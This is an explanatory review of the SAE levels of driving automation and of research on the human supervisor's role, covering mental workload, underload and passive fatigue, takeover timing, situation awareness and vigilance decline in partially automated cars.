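# Levels of driving automation and the human supervisor: role, workload, reaction time and risk

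## The six levels and the human role at each

Driving automation uses hardware and software to do part or all of the work of driving a road vehicle, continuously rather than for a moment. Engineers, regulators and journalists usually describe it on a scale of six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The levels differ in how they divide the work between machine and person, so each level also defines the human's role, which may be to drive, stand by or do nothing.

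The scale comes from J3016, a document first issued in January 2014 by SAE International, an association of aerospace, automotive and commercial-vehicle engineers. SAE took most of the levels from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, which had devised a similar scheme for a report on the legal consequences of automation, and added a sixth level for full automation. It revised the text twice (SAE International, 2016, 2018) before writing the current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), jointly with ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. The committee's chair told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that ISO wanted the whole industry to use the same terms, and that the earlier text had contained a fair amount of North American jargon because Americans were its main authors. Eley, King and colleagues (2024),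 in *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, read the successive editions as a record of what people in the field were learning.

As of December 2026, no newer edition has replaced the 2021 text, though one is in preparation. ISO's version, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO/SAE, 2021), is still in its first edition. The standards seller iTeh lists it as due for revision, with a date of October 2025. DIN, the German standards institute, says the revision project began in August 2023 and lists the new text as a committee draft. In April 2025, SAE International published *Taxonomy and Definitions for Truck and Bus Automated Vehicle Systems*, a companion document for trucks and buses above 10,000 pounds.

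### The terms beneath the levels

The dynamic driving task is all the real-time steering, speed control, watching and responding needed to drive in traffic. It includes planning a lane change and using the indicators or the horn. It excludes strategic decisions about whether to travel, where to go and which route to take. Someone who only enters a destination is therefore doing none of the dynamic driving task.

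SAE International counts a system as driving automation only if it performs part of the driving task on a sustained basis, meaning both during and between events on the road. Automatic emergency braking intervenes only momentarily, so a car with no other automated feature is at level 0. A car with only conventional cruise control, which holds a set speed regardless of the traffic ahead, is also at level 0.

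The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system's makers intend it to work. It can be very narrow. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

Fallback is the response when the system fails or leaves its operational design domain. A human can respond by driving on or by stopping. A system responds by bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state for a vehicle that cannot or should not continue the trip. Depending on the fault and the place, the vehicle may stop in its lane or, in better circumstances, pull onto the shoulder, switch on its hazard lights and summon help.

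### From three questions to six levels

At level 0, the human steers and controls the speed. At level 1, the system does one of the two; the usual example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the vehicle ahead. At level 2, the system does both, but the human watches the road and responds to what is on it. At level 3, the system does that too, and the human provides the fallback. At levels 4 and 5, the system also provides the fallback.

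Levels 4 and 5 differ only in the operational design domain. A level 4 system works within a limited domain, and a level 5 system works wherever a typically skilled person could reasonably drive. A car can still qualify as level 5 if it pulls over to wait out a white-out snowstorm that a human couldn't drive through either, or if it stays inside the United States for purely legal or business reasons.

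Levels 1 and 2 are driver support systems because the human remains the driver. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems (ADSs), which perform the whole dynamic driving task while engaged.

| Level | System's duty | Human's duty | Permitted inattention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Nothing sustained; may warn or intervene briefly in an emergency | Performs the whole dynamic driving task | Brief glances away, as in ordinary driving |
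| 1, Driver Assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest, supervises the system and corrects it at once | As at level 0 |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, responds to events, supervises the system and takes over at once, without waiting for an alert | As at level 0 |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | Performs the whole task within its operational design domain; issues a takeover request when it needs the human | Stays able to drive and alert to requests; provides the fallback | May stop watching the road; may not sleep or leave the driver's seat |
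| 4, High Driving Automation | Performs the whole task and the fallback within its operational design domain | None while the system is engaged | Complete, including sleep, until the domain ends |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | Performs the whole task and the fallback wherever a human could drive | None while the system is engaged | Complete, for the whole trip |

The last column is derived from the duties in the SAE text but does not appear there. The levels are technical categories, not legal ones, and a country's traffic law may be stricter.

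### The step from level 2 to level 3

The human role changes more between some levels than others. From level 1 to level 2, the driver does less with the hands and feet but must still keep watch. The larger change comes at level 3, where the driver no longer has to keep watch.

A level 2 system can recognise and respond to only some of the events on a road, and it is not guaranteed to detect the ones it misses, so the driver cannot rely on it for a warning. The driver has to notice unprompted that the car is too close to the one in front, or has not reacted to an obstacle, and act immediately. A level 3 ADS must detect its own failures and the approaching edge of its operational design domain. It must then issue a takeover request (SAE's term is "request to intervene") to signal that the human must resume driving, and keep driving for at least several seconds to give them time to respond.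 J3016 gives no exact figure. Because the system must give this warning, the person in the seat can reasonably read a book until it comes.

The fallback-ready user need not watch the road but must respond to a takeover request. SAE International calls the required state receptivity, as distinct from monitoring, and compares it to noticing a ringing telephone without having kept watch over it. Receptivity also covers some failures that may not trigger a request. If a front tyre bursts and the car lurches to the left, the user should feel it and take over. The user is not expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror, since the automated driving system (ADS) can drive without it.

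The two levels differ in who has to notice trouble. They can be hard to tell apart from the driver's seat, because in both the car steers itself along a motorway while a person sits behind the wheel.

### The step from level 3 to level 4

At level 4, the human is no longer the fallback either. A level 4 motorway system may still alert the person in the driver's seat that the exit is approaching, but this is not a takeover request in SAE's sense, because safety does not depend on the person's response. If the person is asleep, the ADS brings the car to a minimal risk condition by itself.

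Some level 3 systems can do the same in favourable places, such as where there is a clear shoulder. They remain at level 3 unless they can do it whenever it is needed. A level 3 car may also have a last resort if the user never responds, such as stopping in its lane with the hazard lights on. SAE calls this a failure mitigation strategy and does not count it as fallback.

The user's authority to take back control also changes between levels 3 and 4. A level 3 ADS must hand over the driving as soon as the user demands it, since the user may have felt a fault that the ADS does not monitor, such as a broken suspension part. A level 4 ADS may delay the handover, and SAE gives the examples of a car halfway round a tight curve and a car in a fast convoy with gaps too small for a human driver to manage. In the convoy, the ADS would leave the convoy before handing over.

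Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation...*, gives Waymo's cars as a current example of level 4. Level 3 has been less successful commercially, and Mercedes and BMW are giving it up for now, according to Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*.

### Remote roles

The human does not have to be in the driver's seat, or even in the vehicle. The main additions in the 2021 revision included terms for remote support and a clearer distinction between levels 3 and 4, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021).

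A remote driver performs part or all of the dynamic driving task in real time without sitting at the vehicle's wheel and pedals. The driver may be many miles away or inside the vehicle. For example, someone who holds down a button on the key fob while a car parks is a remote driver, whether they are standing beside the car or sitting in the back seat. Remote driving is not driving automation, because a human is doing the driving.

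A remote fallback-ready user does the job of the level 3 user from elsewhere. While the ADS drives, the remote user stays receptive, and becomes a remote driver if the ADS issues a takeover request. Unlike earlier editions, the 2021 edition allows for a level 3 vehicle built to run with nobody at the wheel, provided the remote user can also perceive evident vehicle failures. This condition looks demanding, because a remote user does not feel a tyre burst.

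A remote assistant gives information or advice to an ADS that has met a situation it cannot manage, while the ADS continues to perform the whole dynamic driving task. In one of SAE's examples, a level 4 vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. The assistant sees through the vehicle's cameras that it is an empty bag and instructs the ADS to proceed. In another, the assistant draws a new path around roadworks. This is still assistance because the ADS steers, brakes and watches the road along the new path. It would be remote driving if the distant person steered the vehicle.

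These distinctions determine a vehicle's level. An ADS that occasionally relies on a remote person for the fallback is at level 3, even if the vehicle is empty, while one that only receives advice from a remote person can be at level 4. A bystander cannot tell which of the two an empty taxi is using.

### One trip, several roles

J3016 assigns levels to features rather than cars, so a single car can have features at several levels. SAE International describes one with level 1 adaptive cruise control, a level 2 highway assistant, a level 3 feature for traffic jams and a level 4 feature for parking.

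A driver backs out of her driveway at level 0, with all driver assistance switched off. On the main road she turns on adaptive cruise control, which is level 1. The car keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead while she steers. On the motorway she engages the highway assistant, and the car now steers as well. This is level 2, and she is still the driver, with the same duty to watch the road as at level 0.

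Ten minutes later the traffic thickens into a jam and she engages the level 3 feature. She is now a fallback-ready user and may answer her email. At 8:25 the jam clears. Free-flowing traffic lies outside the feature's operational design domain, so the ADS issues a takeover request. She looks up, takes the wheel and is the driver again. Her takeover is the fallback, and it involves no minimal risk condition because the car is in working order and she drives on.

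At 8:40 she gets out at a car park and sends the car off to find a space. SAE now calls her a dispatcher because she puts a driverless vehicle into service, and she has no duty to watch it once the ADS is engaged. With a level 2 parking feature, she could stand in the same spot holding down a fob button, but she would be a remote driver and would have to release the button if a dog ran into the car's path. If her motorway feature had been level 4, she would have been a passenger from the entry to the exit and could have slept.

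During this hour, the automation level goes from 0 to 1 to 2 to 3, back to 0, and then to 4. She has to know her new role at each change, even though very little in front of her may look different when the level changes from 2 to 3.

### A level states a design intention

The manufacturer assigns a feature's level based on how the designers intend the feature and the user to share the work of driving. According to SAE International, no complete set of tests could identify or verify that level.

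As a result, a level 5 feature remains at level 5 even if it meets one road it cannot handle. A level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep is still classified as the fallback-ready user. A prototype level 4 ADS remains at level 4 while a safety operator, a person employed to watch it and intervene if it errs, sits behind the wheel. The safety operator's work closely resembles that of a level 2 driver, whatever the level of the system.

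SAE calls the level numbers nominal, meaning that they name categories without ranking them by merit or sophistication. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at level 4 for decades, but a level 3 system for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. A higher level therefore does not by itself mean better engineering or fewer crashes. J3016 imposes no requirements on any system. Safety requirements come from other sources, such as the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems. In June, China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reported that this regulation had been approved.

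### The dispute over the levels

Critics often complain that the levels mislead drivers. The Chinese newspaper 经济日报 (*Economic Daily*) made this case in a December 2026 column, *智能辅助驾驶不是自动驾驶* ("Assisted driving is not automated driving"). More than 70% of new passenger cars in China have level 2 systems, and China has its own national standard with levels 0 to 5, but the newspaper argued that buyers do not clearly understand what they own. It blamed carmakers who advertise "zero takeovers" and hands-off driving, video makers who film themselves looking away from the road, and drivers' own run of uneventful trips.

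In each of two court cases, a driver with an assistance system switched on had struck and killed a man standing on the road after a breakdown. One driver was looking down at his phone at 106 km/h. In the other case, the judgment noted that the level 2 system could not recognise or avoid stationary obstacles on the road. The courts convicted both drivers, which is consistent with J3016, under which a person who neglects the driver's role still has it. That definition settles who was responsible after a crash, but it did not keep either driver attentive.

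Marketers also blur the boundary by inventing levels. Huang (2026) writes in *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model* that the industry is now concentrating on "Level 2+" systems that mimic level 3 performance. SAE rejects all such labels. Terms like "2+" and "2.5" obscure what the user most needs to know, which is whether the human must monitor the driving. The standard is clearer on this point than its critics or the marketers are, and the fault lies in how people use it.

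SAE International expects people to learn what an ADS feature can and cannot do mainly from sources such as the owner's manual, not from J3016. This answer to complaints about public confusion is only partly convincing, because J3016's guiding principles include usefulness in "engineering, law, media, and public discourse". The levels also look like a ranking, since they run from 0 to 5 and end in "full" automation, although J3016 describes them as nominal categories.

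Another objection is that the levels are defined without considering whether a person can do the work the system leaves over. At level 2, the system does most of the visible driving, but the human must watch as closely as if it did none. Level 3 depends on a person being able to put down a book and drive safely within seconds. The same assumption appears in other standards. ISO TC 204's *Driving automation and safety systems* describes international requirements for level 3 motorway systems that are based on the assumption that the fallback-ready user is available and responsive.

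J3016 defines a role as what the design expects of a person, "not necessarily" what that person actually does, and does not evaluate how well people perform it. This seems reasonable, since a classification can define roles without showing that people are good at them. But nobody can infer from a level alone that people can fill its human role, which has to be established from experiments and crash records.

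### Measuring the human side

Mental workload is the share of a person's mental capacity that a task takes up. Researchers often measure it with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate the workload of a task they have just done. Situation awareness is perceiving one's surroundings, understanding what they mean and anticipating what will happen next. A non-driving task is anything a person does during automated driving other than driving or supervising, such as reading.

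Takeover time runs from a takeover request to the human's first deliberate control action, such as braking or turning the wheel. If there is no request, as is normal at level 2, it runs from the critical event. The time budget is the time from the takeover request until the vehicle reaches the hazard or the system's limit. A person who takes four seconds to respond and has a budget of seven has three seconds left to complete the manoeuvre.

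Remote roles also involve latency, the delay between an event or command at one end of a connection and its arrival at the other. One-way latency covers a single direction, such as video travelling from the car to the remote driver. Round-trip latency also includes the time the driver's command takes to reach the car.

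## Mental workload as automation increases

*Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load* (Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee, 2019) treats mental workload as the ratio of a task's demands to the driver's available mental resources. Automation can change both. A system that steers and controls speed removes some demands but adds the task of supervising it, and a driver with little to do may have fewer mental resources available. It is therefore hard to predict whether a level 2 driver has a lower mental workload than someone driving an ordinary car, and studies have found lower, equal and higher workload.

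### How researchers measure workload

The NASA-TLX has six items: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and performance. In the full version, people also judge how much each item matters; the "raw" version skips that step. Researchers often convert the result to a scale from 0 to 100%. The ratings are easy to collect and reflect how much effort the driver feels, but they reduce a whole drive to one number. Physical demand also falls almost by definition when a car steers itself, so the total can drop even if the mental work stays the same. *AV-TLX for measuring (mental) workload while driving AVs* (2025) adapts the questionnaire to automated vehicles.

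The detection-response task measures a driver's spare mental capacity. Every three to five seconds the driver hears a tone or feels a buzz on the arm, and presses a button attached to a finger. The more capacity driving takes up, the more slowly the driver responds and the more signals they miss. Drowsiness also slows responses (Lohani, Cooper and colleagues, 2021, *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands*), so a slow response can mean too much work or too little.

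Physiological measures of workload don't interrupt the driver, but they also respond to other things. *A Review of Psychophysiological Measures to Assess Cognitive States in Real-World Driving* reports that as drivers' mental tasks get harder, heart rate rises in steps and the time between heartbeats varies less. Movement, speech and breathing also affect the heart. Pupils widen under mental load, but also in dim light. In *Mental workload accumulation effect of mobile phone distraction in L2 autopilot mode*, fatigue and the workload from phone calls had opposite effects on pupil size after 50 to 60 minutes of manual driving.

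These methods can disagree even when each works properly, because they measure different things: felt effort, spare capacity and bodily arousal. A driver who is comfortable but bored and slow to react would report low workload and have a calm heart rate, yet appear overloaded on the detection task. Researchers still disagree about how far to trust self-ratings. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) relies mainly on the NASA-TLX because it has agreed with objective measures in automotive studies. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) cites several studies in which self-ratings and other indicators diverged. The same methods and doubts apply to remote operators, whose workload can also increase with network delay and the number of vehicles per person.

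### The 2014 benchmark

An early benchmark, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014), averaged self-ratings of workload from 32 studies, most of which used the NASA-TLX and the rest a similar effort scale. It also averaged results from 12 studies in which people did as many small tasks as they could on an in-car screen. The paper counted any system that both steered and controlled speed as "highly automated driving".

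| Measure | Manual driving | Adaptive cruise control | Highly automated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload, each study counting equally | 43.5% | 38.6% | 22.7% |
| Self-rated workload, weighted by sample size | 42.9% | 38.9% | 23.7% |
| Screen tasks completed, each study counting equally | 100% | 112% | 261% |
| Screen tasks completed, weighted by sample size | 100% | 111% | 252% |

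The direction of the effect seems reliable. Workload ratings were lower under high automation than in manual driving in all 15 studies that compared them, and lower with adaptive cruise control in 22 of 24. Counting every study equally gives a study with eight drivers the same influence as one with 56, but weighting the studies made little difference.

The size of the effect is less certain. The three averages come from partly different sets of studies, so some of the gap between 38.6% and 22.7% may come from differences between the studies rather than between the systems. Many of the original papers did not report standard deviations, so the reviewers could not calculate a standardised effect. Workload under high automation ranged from 11% to 40% across individual studies.

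Nearly all the drives took place in simulators, and they lasted an hour on average. It isn't clear which way this biases the ratings. In matched experiments, workload has typically been higher in real cars than in simulators, yet commuters using adaptive cruise control on a familiar route rated their workload at only 14%. The simulator studies cannot show how workload changes over months of use, or when a mistake could kill someone.

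The category is also too broad to be useful today, because it mixes systems that a driver must watch with systems that a driver may ignore. Stapel and colleagues identified six conditions in the review that would now count as level 2. In these, automation lowered self-rated workload by 13.5 points, compared with about 21 for the whole group.

The tasks behind the 261% figure were visual, so people could do more of them simply because they no longer had to look at the road. In studies with non-visual tasks, such as remembering words over a hands-free phone or playing Twenty Questions, de Winter and colleagues found no significant difference between automated and manual driving. The evidence that automation left drivers with more mental capacity to spare is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it let them look away from the road, although few studies used non-visual tasks.

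In one simulator experiment, heart rate averaged 82.3 beats a minute in manual driving, 78.0 with adaptive cruise control and 75.6 under high automation. This decline doesn't establish that automation reduces workload, because everyone drove manually first and with high automation last, and heart rates tend to fall anyway as people get used to an experiment.

### Partial automation on its own

Vasta and Biondi looked only at level 2. They combined 41 studies that compared partial automation with manual driving. The studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, had 1,482 participants in total. Vasta and Biondi expressed each result as a standardised mean change, which is the difference between the two modes measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small change, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

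The change in workload was 0.04, with manual driving very slightly more demanding. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 0.15, so the result is compatible with no difference. With the automation on, however, drivers looked away from the road more and at the road less, a medium-sized change of 0.51. They also did more non-driving tasks (0.28), but three simulator samples produced most of that effect, and the change in the on-road samples (0.11) was not statistically significant.

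Vasta and Biondi found signs of publication bias in the results on workload and non-driving tasks, but not in those on where drivers look. Journals had probably published too few null results. The missing studies would mostly have reported no difference, which strengthens the paper's conclusion about workload but weakens its finding on non-driving tasks. The change in where drivers look is the most robust of the three results.

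Part of the disagreement between earlier studies comes from the choice of measure. On behavioural measures, nearly all of them detection-response times, workload was slightly higher under partial automation than in manual driving (0.13). Self-rated workload was lower under automation (0.23), but not significantly, and physiological measures showed no difference. Self-ratings also depended on whether drivers had a side task. When they had one in both modes, they rated manual driving as clearly more demanding (0.58), but when they had none, the ratings did not differ.

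Experience and freedom of choice may explain some of the rest. In a 2023 study that Vasta and Biondi include, Cooper and colleagues had 30 people drive for six to eight weeks. For part of that time the drivers were told whether to use the automation, and otherwise they chose for themselves. The results differed between these two conditions. Vasta and Biondi suggest that being made to use a system may cause some of the workload that researchers attribute to the system itself.

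The overall null result has a weakness that more studies wouldn't fix. Pooling the detection task with the other measures requires treating a slow response as a sign of high workload, but Vasta and Biondi warn that it may sometimes reflect low workload. If the sample includes both overloaded and drowsy drivers, two real effects could cancel out and produce an average near zero.

Still, the two reviews conflict less than they seem to. Much of the large drop in the 2014 figures came from systems that didn't need constant monitoring, whereas a level 2 driver has to monitor all the time. This suggests that removing the duty to monitor reduces workload far more than handing over steering and speed control does. A level 4 passenger, who has no driving duty, should have no driving workload.

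### What owners feel and what the detection task shows

Stapel and colleagues tested this on Dutch motorways with a Tesla Model S and 16 drivers. Eight owned Teslas and were used to Autopilot, and eight had never used driving automation. Each drove with and without Autopilot on the busy Amsterdam ring road and on a straight, quiet motorway. They did the detection-response task for five minutes in each condition. Missing data reduced the groups to seven owners and eight new users for the ratings, and to six owners and eight new users for the detection task.

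| Road and group | Self-rated workload, manual | Self-rated workload, Autopilot | Response time, manual | Response time, Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy, owners | 48.3% | 24.3% | 491 ms | 548 ms |
| Busy, new users | 42.6% | 42.9% | 460 ms | 532 ms |
| Quiet, owners | 32.0% | 10.2% | 386 ms | 379 ms |
| Quiet, new users | 29.6% | 24.7% | 420 ms | 451 ms |

The owners felt that Autopilot cut their workload by half or more, while the new users felt almost no difference. The detection task showed no reduction in workload for either group. Averaged over both roads, responses were 38 milliseconds slower with Autopilot on. This slowing is modest but not trivial, since driving by hand typically adds about 52 milliseconds to a response compared with not driving. The slowing was larger on the busy road (64 milliseconds) than on the quiet one (13 milliseconds), though the difference between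 roads fell just short of statistical significance. Heart rate showed no effect of automation.

Stapel and colleagues argue that drowsiness does not explain the effect. Drivers reported no extra sleepiness with the automation on, their responses did not slow over time, and the effect was larger in heavy traffic, where drowsiness should be least likely. The researchers conclude that attentive monitoring takes real effort and that drivers underestimate it.

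This evidence is persuasive within limits, but the groups were very small. The researchers recruited the owners through a Tesla forum, and the owners' fondness for the car may have biased their ratings. A safety instructor sat beside every driver, and the researchers repeatedly told everyone to stay attentive. The experiment therefore measured the workload of supervising properly, which may not be how owners supervise on an ordinary commute.

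Other on-road ratings vary widely. In *Acclimatizing to automation* (Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), nine test drivers followed a lead car on English motorways with Autopilot on for about an hour in total. They rated their workload at 21% after the first half and 16% after the second, and their average heart rate fell from 71 to 66 beats per minute. There was no manual drive for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show whether automation lowered their workload. In an earlier test of a prototype that also suggested when to overtake, drivers new to the system rated their workload at 42% in automated driving and 27% in manual driving.

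*Driver's Arousal and Workload under Partial Vehicle Automation* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest of these road experiments, done for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US road-safety charity. The 71 drivers each drove up to four level 2 cars (a Cadillac, a Nissan, a Tesla and a Volvo) on two interstate highways. With automation on, they responded a little more slowly on the detection task and missed slightly more signals. They also showed less alpha activity, a brain rhythm that the researchers treat as a sign of inattention. The researchers concluded that the drivers were, if anything, paying more attention to the road.

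The interpretation of alpha activity is not settled, since Vasta and Biondi associate more of it with higher workload and fatigue. This matters little here because the differences accounted for at most 2.7% of the variation in any measure, and Strayer and colleagues concluded that there were "no meaningful differences" in arousal or workload. In a journal paper from the same team on apparently the same 71 drivers, Lohani and colleagues found no significant difference in heart rate, heart-rate variability or detection times. Their statistical analysis also gave strong evidence that there was no effect.

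This result is reassuring about beginners. The drivers had never used partial automation, had just received training, and drove for about 20 minutes at a time with a researcher in the passenger seat. They were also not allowed to use their phones, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's summary (2020), published under the same title. More than 80% said they would not feel comfortable using the system without watching it closely. An owner alone in the car after a year of uneventful trips may feel differently, and the foundation warned that earlier work had found more distraction once the novelty wore off.

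### Underload and passive fatigue

Underload is a state in which a task demands so little that the person does it badly. The concept is based on the Yerkes-Dodson model of 1908, in which people perform best at a moderate level of arousal and worse when arousal is lower or higher.

Someone steering by hand has to look at the road and correct the wheel at least every three seconds or so, which leaves little opportunity for their attention to drift. At level 2, drivers start to give the road less attention once the system steers, because nothing then forces them to look back at it. According to the psychologists Mark Young and Neville Stanton, a person's total mental capacity also shrinks when demand is low, so some of the capacity that automation appears to free up is unavailable when the driver needs it.

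Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017), in *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, proposed underload as a separate cause because drivers had shown problems after only a few minutes of automation, too soon to be explained by mental fatigue from a long drive.

Passive fatigue, the tiredness that comes from watching something monotonous rather than from hard work, builds up more slowly. Arousal falls, the mind wanders and reactions slow. In one test-track experiment, 8 of 30 people in an automated car fell asleep, even though the researchers had told them that the steering might fail and need correcting.

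Drivers who notice that they are flagging can force themselves to concentrate, which pushes workload back up and is unpleasant to sustain, or they can find something else to do. Vasta and Biondi favour the second explanation for drivers' glances away from the road. They suggest that people adjust their activity to keep their workload comfortable, as when they pick up a phone at a red light. This would also explain how average workload can stay the same while attention to the road declines.

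Underload is a risk at level 2 but not inevitable, and the evidence on when it sets in is mixed. In a simulator study, Saxby and colleagues found that people rated automated and manual driving about equally hard after 10 minutes, but manual driving as considerably harder after 50. Manual driving had become more tiring, while the ratings for automated driving stayed flat. In three other studies, detection times lengthened faster under partial automation than in manual driving, which is consistent with passive fatigue but could also indicate rising workload. McDonnell and colleagues, however, found that responses got quicker over the automated drive. Neither the Dutch nor the American road experiment showed underload, but their automated stretches lasted only 10 to 20 minutes and the drivers were accompanied.

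### Why workload can jump at a takeover

Workload is the ratio of demand to resources, which is why a quiet drive can turn into overload within a second. In an invented example, an alert driver has 100 units of mental capacity and driving a certain stretch by hand takes 50, so workload is 50%. With the automation on, monitoring takes 15 units, but the bored driver has only 60 available, so workload is 15/60, or 25%.

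When the system hands back control, the driver needs the original 50 units for driving and perhaps another 25 to work out what has gone wrong and where the other cars are. If capacity has not recovered, workload is 75/60, or 125%, and the driver cannot do everything the task requires. The driver may brake without checking the mirror, for example. For a fully alert driver, the same takeover would produce a workload of 75/100, or 75%, which is demanding but manageable. A level 3 user who has been reading knows even less about the traffic at the start and has more to catch up on. More warning helps because it spreads the extra work over a longer time and allows capacity to recover.

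The detection task can reveal a workload peak like this, which a questionnaire completed after the drive will mostly miss. In the Dutch experiment, drivers responded about a quarter of a second more slowly during lane changes on the busy road than at other times. That difference was several times the average effect of automation.

Direct measurements of takeovers fit the theory less well. Twelve test drivers each went through about a dozen handovers in 20 minutes but rated their overall workload at only 19%. Those handovers were not urgent, though, and the drivers were experienced. In a simulator study of an automated convoy, another car cut in dangerously close, and the drivers' average heart rate fell slightly. Half of the 20 drivers never braked, so some may not have recognised the emergency in time to react, and workload can jump only once a driver realises that there is something to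 do.

### Lower workload and safer supervision

Carmakers and drivers can reasonably argue that a lighter workload makes supervision safer, because a person who no longer has to keep the car in its lane has more attention left for a child on the pavement or brake lights three cars ahead.

De Winter and colleagues found experiments in which drivers noticed more of their surroundings when using automation. In one, researchers froze a driving simulator, blanked the screens and asked drivers about the traffic around them. Those using adaptive cruise control scored 83% and manual drivers 68%. In another, soldiers in a real convoy spotted 47% of the objects placed along the route when the vehicle drove itself and 39% when they drove it, but the researchers had told them to look for objects. The result reversed when simulator drivers had a visual task to do inside the car. Those with high automation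 noticed 63% of the sheep and police cars that appeared at the roadside, compared with 77% for manual drivers, in a sample of only six.

Many people, if free to choose, use their spare mental capacity for something other than the road. In a simulator, drivers used a DVD player 2.6% of the time in manual driving, 4% with adaptive cruise control and 32.5% under high automation.

In one simulator study, a car ahead braked hard just as the automated speed control failed. Drivers took 1.60 seconds to brake after first looking at the hazard, compared with 0.85 seconds in manual driving. In another study, where drivers got no warning of the failure, 43% of those under high automation passed the point at which a crash became unavoidable, compared with 22% of those using adaptive cruise control. But inattentive drivers who were warned five or seven seconds ahead avoided a stationary obstacle by steering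 or braking. The outcome depended more on the warning and on where the driver had been looking than on how hard the driver had been working.

So the claim fails as a general rule, because low workload helps a driver who uses the spare attention to watch the traffic but harms one who watches a film or dozes off. Normal workload does not guarantee safe supervision either. In the 2025 meta-analysis, drivers looked away more even though their workload did not change. The Tesla owners are the most worrying case because they felt half as busy but had no extra capacity on the detection task. A driver who trusts that feeling will wrongly think they can spare attention for a text message.

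These findings do not prove that automation causes more crashes, because a supervisor's slow response is dangerous only to the extent that the automation needs human intervention. De Winter and colleagues point out that the emergencies in these experiments would not arise if the automation were reliable. In one of the military trials, the automated vehicle reacted to unexpected events slightly faster than human drivers, and its stopping distance was 8.5 metres shorter.

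## Attention and situation awareness while supervising

A level 2 system can fail without any sign. If its sensors do not detect a stopped van, the car holds its speed and the dashboard does not change. Researchers call this a silent failure.

### One missed hazard in three stages

The engineer Mica Endsley defined situation awareness as three stages: perception, comprehension and projection (anticipating what comes next). *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* applies her definition to automated cars.

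Suppose a driver is following a lorry on a motorway at 110 km/h with a level 2 system on. A van has broken down in the lane. The lorry swings out, and the van comes into view 120 metres ahead. The time left before the driver must start braking is

t = d/v − v/(2a)

where d is the distance, v the speed and a the deceleration. At 30.6 m/s, with hard braking of 8 m/s², this gives 3.9 − 1.9, or about two seconds.

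The driver can lose those two seconds at any of Endsley's stages. If she is reading a message, she doesn't perceive the van. If she sees it but takes it for slow-moving traffic, her comprehension has failed. If she sees that it is stationary but does nothing because she wrongly expects her car to brake, the failure is in projection. A supervisor has to predict the automation as well as the traffic, while a driver working the pedals herself knows whether the car is about to brake.

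An alert that brings the driver's eyes back to the road corrects only the first of these failures. Much of the research has the same limit. Many experimenters now track eye movements instead of freezing the simulator to question the driver, because freezing it interrupts the drive. Eye movements show where the driver looked, but they are much weaker evidence of what the driver understood or expected.

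### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervising automation is hard in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), an essay mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a process partly because they consider human operators unreliable, but they leave the operators whatever they could not automate. This usually includes watching the automation and stepping in when it goes wrong. People are bad at watching something when very little happens. They also lose manual skill without practice, and the moment when they must take over is likely to be unusually difficult.

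Supervising a car gets harder as its automation improves, because the driver intervenes less often. Correcting a car that drifts out of its lane every ten minutes keeps the driver alert and in practice. If the car makes a serious mistake only once in 200 hours, a commuter who uses it for an hour each working day gets to practice intervening about once a year.

This argument concerns the driver's performance, and it doesn't follow that the driver and car together become less safe. The rate of uncaught failures is the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures the driver misses. In a hypothetical example, a poor system fails once every 10 hours and its wary driver misses 5% of the failures, so one goes uncaught every 200 hours. A better system fails once every 100 hours. If its driver misses 30% of the failures, one goes uncaught every 333 hours, which is safer than the poor system. If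 the driver misses 60%, one goes uncaught every 167 hours, which is more dangerous. The dispute is therefore largely about how fast the missed share grows as failures become rarer.

Some researchers would rather have the computer supervise the human driver. De Winter and co-authors, who assumed that humans are probably inadequate supervisors of today's driving automation, ran a simulator study with 91 participants. They tested designs in which the human drives and the computer takes control only when an eye tracker detects distraction.

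### Vigilance over time

Vigilance is the ability to keep detecting rare signals over a long period. In experiments prompted by wartime radar work and published in 1950, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for an occasional double jump. Their detection rate fell within the first half hour even though they were trying to do the task, which distinguishes a decline in vigilance from a decision to stop watching.

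Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, looked for the same decline in drivers. Participants sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes, and their only task was to monitor the road for hazards. They detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018), and their reactions slowed. They also rated the monitoring as demanding and stressful.

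Everyone in that experiment supervised automation, so the decline could have come from the long, dull drive rather than from the automation. A later experiment by Greenlee's group compared level 2 with manual driving. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) reports that, over that experiment's 40 minutes, overall hazard detection did not differ significantly between the two conditions but deteriorated more steeply under level 2. As the drive went on, level 2 drivers gave more false alarms and became worse at telling hazards from harmless events.

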